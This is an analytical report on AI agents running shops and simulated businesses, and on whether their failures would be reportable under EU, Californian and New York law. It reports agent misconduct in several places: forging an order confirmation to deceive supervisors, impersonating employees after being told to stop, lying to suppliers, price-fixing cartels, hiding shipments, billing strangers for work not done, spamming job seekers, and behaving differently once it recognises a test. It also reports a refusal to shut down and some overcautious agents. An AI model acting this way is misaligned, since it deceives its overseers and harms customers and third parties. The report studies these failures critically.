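- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
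- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list resembles the OECD's, but it includes harm to property only if the harm is serious. The Act doesn't say how large a loss must be to qualify, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that it leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Still, the first shop's loss of about $230 is unlikely to count as serious.

Point (c) does not include the word "serious", so an event that causes little damage could qualify. According to an April headline, Luna was paying female employees less in San Francisco. If an agent did that in Stockholm, it could breach EU law on equal pay, which would bring it closer to a serious incident than the tungsten cube sales were.

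The duty to report under the European Commission's *Article 73* applies only to high-risk systems and falls on the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system. The provider has to tell the authorities of the country where the incident happened within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. San Francisco, New York and London are outside the EU, so the Stockholm café is the business most likely to come under the Act.

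### Tests on real people

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. But it does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", according to the text published by ETO, a research project that collects AI laws.

The Act defines real-world testing narrowly. The test must be temporary, take place outside a laboratory or simulation, and use the system for its intended purpose. It must also gather reliable data and check whether the system complies with the Act. *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, lists further conditions for tests outside official test programmes. The national authority must approve the provider's plan, though in some countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it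 must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

Under this law, an event can be both part of a test and a reportable incident. If a serious incident happens during the test, the provider has to report it under the same article as any other serious incident. The provider must also reduce the risk immediately, or suspend or end the test. For example, if a company tests a hiring agent on real applicants, with official approval, and the agent rejects women because they are women, the test has served its purpose, but the company probably also has an incident to report.

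Participants must also give informed consent beforehand. SpringLex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) lists what they need to know, including the purpose of the test, any inconvenience it may cause them and their right to leave at any time. The provider must date and document the consent and give them a copy.

That would partly meet Willison's objection that the café took up the time of people who had not opted in. Job applicants would clearly count as participants. It is less clear whether an official who opens an email from the agent "participates" in the test. If the official does, Mona could hardly have written to the licensing office, because the official would have had to consent first.

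The café probably doesn't qualify as this kind of testing anyway, because Andon Labs opened it to find out how agents fail, which is a broader aim than checking compliance with the Act. The research exemption still doesn't cover the café. Andon Labs put the system into service when Mona began running a real café, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU.

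The company might have a stronger claim to another exemption, for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It has said that the café is not a commercial venture, but the café sells coffee to the public and employs baristas, so "solely" would be hard to defend.

### Why hiring matters more than selling

Selling snacks is not a high-risk use of AI under the Act. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the main high-risk areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, but does not list retail. An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but an agent that prices snacks performs no safety function.

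An agent that recruits people is different. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the employment category covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Mona advertised jobs and hired two baristas.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes an applicant-ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, but exempts a tool that only schedules interviews. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether the system materially influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it. By that test, human review would not have kept Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker out of the high-risk category if the shop had been in the EU.

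Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended. Claudius once offered a customer a job as a security guard, but nobody had set it up to recruit, so the offer would probably not have made the snack shop high-risk. Andon Labs could argue that it built Mona to run a café and that hiring was incidental, but that argument is weak because a new café needs staff and the company left the hiring to Mona. But the Commission's guidelines were still drafts in August 2026, and none of the examples on its page is an agent that runs a whole business.

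### The delay until December 2027

Even if Mona is high-risk, Andon Labs very probably does not have to report its failures yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Published guides disagree about whether the amending regulation delayed the duty to report. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says that the article took effect on 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The regulation does not change Article 73's date, but it postpones the article that determines which systems are high-risk. The duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until that article takes effect, and the later date makes more sense in practice.

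The rules might not apply to Mona even after that date. They will cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly from then on. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 in 2026, which might have been a significant change but came too early to count. Another change of model in 2028 could bring Mona under the rules.

A separate EU rule already requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins distinguishes this duty from the one on high-risk systems. In principle it could apply to Google or OpenAI, whose models ran the café, but the 120 eggs and some misleading emails fall far short of a serious incident.

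### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most advanced ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the kind of company it targets, whereas Andon Labs builds its agents on their models. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines four kinds:

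- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

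*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that for the last kind, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages, and a billion dollars is more than four million times the first shop's loss.

The exception for evaluations doesn't cover every test. If researchers build a test to see whether a model will deceive its developer, and it does, they don't have to report it. If the model does the same thing unprompted while running a shop, the exception doesn't apply, even if the shop is an experiment. The newsroom trial was red teaming, but it was designed to find out whether people could trick Claudius, not to make Claudius deceive Anthropic. The exception also covers only deception, so a loss of control that injured someone during a test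 would still be reportable.

One of Andon Labs' agents deceived the people supervising it by forging and forwarding an order confirmation. But Andon Labs had not developed the model, and the missing snack order did not indicate a catastrophic risk.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the final version adopted some of California's key definitions. The Act uses the same term as California's law, "critical safety incident", and the results for the shops are probably the same under both.

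New York's and California's laws differ more clearly in how quickly developers must report incidents. New York gives them 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York also exempts academic research, but that would not obviously help a company running a shop. Reports in New York must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A serious enough incident at Anthropic's New York office shop could be an example of internal use.

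### The laws applied to four events

The table assumes each event happens again in the EU, California and New York after all the rules have taken effect. These are the conditions most likely to create a duty to report.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-cost sales | No: not high-risk, and a small loss. Almost certain | No: no injury or catastrophe. Almost certain | No. Very likely |
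| Invented payment account | No: not high-risk, and any lost payment would be small. Almost certain | No: no injury or catastrophe. Almost certain | No. Very likely |
| Forged board papers | No: not high-risk, and a small loss. Almost certain | No: a customer deceived the agent. Almost certain | No. Very likely |
| Emails in employees' names | Probably not: perhaps high-risk, but slight harm. Fairly sure | No: the agent misled officials, not its model's developer. Almost certain | No. Very likely |

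The emails are the least certain case. If Mona's hiring makes it a high-risk system, its provider has to report any serious incident it causes, even one unrelated to hiring. A lawyer could argue that Mona misused two employees' personal data by signing their names, and that this breached EU rules protecting a fundamental right. Nobody has reported that either employee was harmed, and an authority might well consider the matter too small, although (c) sets no minimum harm.

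### A low threshold or a high one

Under the OECD's definition, a badly priced hat can count as an incident, while California's law would not require a report even if every shop in these trials went bankrupt. There are good reasons to set the threshold for a legal duty much higher than the one for a public register, because a register entry obliges nobody to act, whereas a report under the AI Act obliges the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures. If every underpriced hat started that process, officials would have less time for cases such as a hiring system that discriminated against thousands of applicants.

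The argument for a low reporting threshold is that small failures come before serious ones. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 gives early warning as one purpose of reporting, but a rule that requires reports only after serious harm can't give much warning of the first case. California's clause on deception can give earlier warning because it doesn't require an injury, but it applies only when the deception shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

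Registers also let outsiders learn from a failure. California's emergency office publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, and LawAI warns that the public might not be able to see the companies' reports. A café owner considering using an agent like Mona would learn little from the summary.

Even with a low threshold, an event may go unrecorded. In early August, three months after Andon Labs described the emails, the AI Incident Database's page on the company still listed only the newsroom trial. A less candid company could probably have kept quiet about the emails without breaking any of these laws. That is easy to accept for tungsten cubes sold too cheaply, but harder for an agent that impersonated a second employee after its operator had told it to stop, because the small amount of damage is weak evidence of what the same agent might do with more authority.

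## How much the trials can prove about AI agents in business

The trials are good evidence that certain failures happen, but poor evidence of how often they happen, what causes them, or whether a person would have run the shops better. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran one version of each shop at a time, for one group of customers, and usually changed several things at once.

### One run of each shop

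A single run can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the top scorer in the original Vending-Bench, but its worst run alone would have made it look useless. Anthropic's first shop was also a single run, so nobody knows how much better or worse the same model would have done in another month with the same tools.

The second phase lasted longer, but the model, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed during it. Just to separate the effects of a better model and better tools, Anthropic would have needed four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools.

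The companies that ran the trials also wrote most of the reports. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs sells tests of models and now offers a system for running businesses with them. Both gain if people believe that AI shopkeepers are nearly ready, so their accounts of failure are more credible than their accounts of success. But the companies also chose which failures to report, and a company writing for the public will prefer an unusual failure, such as an onion contract, to a routine one, such as a week of late deliveries.

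### A profit without accounts

Anthropic published charts of the second phase's profits but no accounts, and the missing costs matter because people did much of the work. In its acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks Andon Labs for keeping the fridges stocked, two people for doing the same in their own offices, and two more for sales advice. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it might help an agent with ordering and restocking "for a fee", and that its staff handled refunds by hand. Neither company gives the size of the fee or says whether it was deducted from the profits in the charts.

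These invented figures for one week show how much that could matter:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $500 |
| Cost of the goods sold | −$350 |
| Profit before labour | $150 |
| Restocking, 8 hours at $20 | −$160 |
| Result after labour | −$10 |
| Running the model | −$40 |
| Final result | −$50 |

The week would look profitable on a chart that stopped at the third line. At these prices, the shop can pay for at most seven and a half hours of human labour a week, which would leave nothing to pay for the model.

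Running the model can cost far more than everything else an AI agent spends on a business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 on real transactions, and running the models cost about $2,800.

Restocking labour affects whether the business is viable, but it matters less in judging the agent as a manager, because the fridge would need filling under a human manager too. Anthropic does not report how many hours people spent correcting the agent's decisions, which one would need to know to judge it.

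### What one live trial can establish

One case is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen. For example, Andon Labs' agents once saw only people's display names on Slack. Someone made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human still had to make the final purchase. This case alone shows that a display name doesn't prove who someone is and that the human purchasing step was worth having.

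The August report shows that agents running on other companies' models invent facts too. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. No such tool existed, but when Backlund challenged the agent, it gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. Another, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, claimed that a pricing team reviewed its prices. When asked who was on the team, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, and then made up four people.

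The absence of a failure proves much less. In the same report, Andon Labs said it had never seen an agent refuse to be shut down, across seven machines and more than 500 users. Ten months later, Fortune's Vendo refused to terminate itself, though that case was ambiguous.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

Researchers can repeat a simulation under the same conditions, which they could not do with the shops. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs for a simulated year. Its score is the money in its account at the end, and it is told that only its bank balance counts. Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go bankrupt, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original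 test.

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. All three did far better than the models of early 2025, even though the test is harder.

In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four such games from September. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

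All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 and was refused, then told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false quote. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

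Some models also fixed prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model doesn't need to lie to score well, however, since Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied.

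These results have their own weaknesses, because a language model plays the suppliers and may accept claims that a real wholesaler would check. Researchers who built a simulated start-up, covered in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, criticise Vending-Bench because its suppliers can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. The soda supplier that matched an invented quote may be an example. Their own test uses fixed rules, and only three of its fourteen models ever finished above their starting capital.

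The models may also recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 remembered from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a price elasticity, and it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and it paid about 40 per cent more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution only partly explained its low score.

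Knowing that it is being tested can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls these results very tentative, but they are a reason to keep running trials with real customers, because a model can't learn from papers how those customers will behave.

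### AutoVend: agents against a simple program

A useful comparison for an AI shopkeeper is software with no language model. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a simulated network of 20 vending machines in factories, offices, homes and other sites. One agent ran all of them for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Goods took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving them to a machine required a staff visit, which cost 35 yuan per machine per day. The simulation therefore includes the cost of restocking labour, which may be missing from Anthropic's charts.

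Shi and colleagues based customer demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. In a check against later sales, the simulation came within 0.7 per cent of the total volume. They did not validate how customers respond to prices, so the results are a better guide to managing stock than to setting prices.

The rule-based program estimated demand from the previous 30 days, restocked each site weekly and tried small price changes to see which raised profit. It had no more information than the agents. Each agent had three runs, and the scores below are cash plus unexpired stock at cost:

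| | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Compared with the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | +47% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | −30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | −37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | −51% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | −57% |

All 15 runs made money, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. The other 12 all failed to, so bad luck in one or two runs can't explain the result. A single run would still have been a poor guide to some models. Kimi K3 faced the same simulated world each time, yet the standard deviation of its scores was 46 per cent of their mean.

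Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock and had the best prices of any agent for the goods on its shelves. But its machines were empty on a quarter of all site-days, even while it had suitable products in the warehouse. In the spring of 2025, Claudius had reordered reliably but priced badly. The newer Claude had the opposite problem, but it had 20 machines to fill and nobody asking for discounts.

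Shi and colleagues' test was limited to only three runs in one simulated world and five models, some of them small and cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek's model, but its assets grew only 2.9 times as much.

### Fifteen real businesses in December 2026

In Andon Labs' latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), models invent businesses, sell to real customers and compete for the highest profit. Faisal (2026) describes the trial in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each launched five online businesses on 30 November and ran them for 77 hours. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

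On 5 December, all fifteen businesses stood at a loss, with 12 sales between them:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $697.91 | $0 | $128 |
| Combined loss of five businesses | $1,013 | $447 | $1,282 |
| Average loss | $203 | $89 | $256 |

The total loss was $2,742, not counting the cost of the models. Astra won without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned customers away. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it by $89 per business, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at commerce.

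Claude's Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales, taking in about $338 and spending roughly $840, for a loss of $503. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Claude turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people, according to Faisal. This is the trial's closest comparison with humans, but it is a loose one, because a typical business has been running for much longer than the trial's 77 hours. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days. The trial shows that these models could not make a quick profit from scratch, but not whether the businesses would have become profitable with more time.

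The ban on contacting strangers was sensible. Bottleneck Labs ran a trial of seven agents without such a ban. None of them earned anything, but one running on Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The organisers voided the invoices at once, but the recipients had never agreed to take part.

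### Which explanation of the failures fits best

Anthropic's preferred explanation, over-helpfulness, fits the discounts. It also fits Andon Labs' observation that when its agents deceived people in 2025, they were nearly always making things up to please a customer. But nobody in AutoVend asks for favours, and four of the five agents still did worse than a simple program. In Vending-Bench 2, some of the newest models refuse most refunds and lie to get lower prices. Eagerness to please therefore seems to depend on a model's training and instructions, and an agent without it may cheat people instead.

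In early 2025, poor memory was a strong explanation for the agents' failures. That explanation is weaker now, because models get through a simulated year and AutoVend's agents had a notebook that survived when the program shortened their history. Even so, GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units of a product at each of four sites when the warehouse held only three. It corrected the error, then made the same four requests five days later, although it could have recorded the lesson in its notebook. Luna's forgotten staff handbook was a similar case.

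Weak tools can explain some of the first shop's losses, since Claudius had no reliable record of what its goods had cost, but not much of what happened in AutoVend, where agents had 18 tools and could search their own sales records in detail. The agents in MMM-Bench had bank accounts and web hosting, and could start sub-agents.

A lack of verification fits the widest range of cases. On day 170 of one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and planned 49 deliveries to machines. The simulation rejected all 49 because the products Kimi K3 had chosen were not in stock. The agents also could have checked but did not in the cases of Claudius's tungsten prices, Vendo's false notes and the mistaken beliefs about deliveries in the original Vending-Bench.

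This explanation partly just describes the agents' failure to check, without giving a reason for it. It also can't account for Seymour Cash, who gave in to forged board minutes after Claudius had identified them as fake. Helpfulness, or a tendency of two similar models to persuade each other, fits that case better. The explanation also doesn't cover the newer failures of excessive caution, such as Astra's unsold services, Fable's small orders and Sonnet's empty machines.

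Researchers could test the explanation by requiring only some agents to check stock and prices before acting, in experiments similar to those Shi and colleagues propose. Anthropic made price checks compulsory without a comparison group, and they seemed to help. Required checks are the best-supported remedy for anyone deploying an agent now, along with spending and price limits that no conversation can change. The controlled tests offer little guidance on customers like the Wall Street Journal's reporters, because neither Vending-Bench 2 nor AutoVend was built around customers who forge documents.

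### Could a person run the machine better?

When Petersson said in June 2026 that humans could hardly do much better, he was talking about the machine in Anthropic's office. He said it had become "a bit boring" after six months because it was doing so well. Lichtenberg also reports Petersson's estimates of how many years AI is from replacing the people who run a business: zero for a vending machine company, perhaps two for something like Walmart and perhaps five for health care.

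He offered no figures for the machine, and Andon Labs' own estimate for its simulation points the other way. Epoch AI reports that the company thinks a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2. Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484 is about 26 per cent of that. But the $63,000 is an estimate, not a score that a person achieved in the simulation. A real office machine also has a limited number of customers, so a skilled manager may have much less room to improve on the agent.

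AutoVend gives mixed support to Petersson's claim. GPT-6.1 Sol's large lead over the program makes it plausible that the best agents already manage stock better than many human operators. But Anthropic's shop ran on Claude, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished with less than half the program's assets. Petersson may still be right about the office machine, since running it is a much smaller job than running 20 sites. His claim is an informed opinion from someone who has watched the machine closely and has a company to promote.

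Andon Labs could compare agents with people by having them take turns running the same machines, with the same budget, tools and choice of products. Both could answer customers through the same Slack account, so that employees wouldn't treat the human differently. The company would have to record sales, refunds, missing stock, model costs and every hour spent restocking or correcting the manager's mistakes. Other machines could run on a simple stock-control program for comparison.

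The test would need to be fairly long. A common rule of thumb for the number of weeks each kind of manager needs is:

weeks = 16 × (spread of weekly profit ÷ difference worth detecting)²

If weekly profit typically varies by $100 around its average and a difference of $50 would matter, each kind of manager needs 64 machine-weeks to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. This assumes that the weeks are independent. With the seven machines that Andon Labs had in August 2025, comparing people and agents would take just over 18 weeks, and adding the simple program would extend the trial to about 27. To confirm Petersson's claim, the results would have to rule out a human advantage of more than $50 a week, after counting the hours people spent helping the agent.
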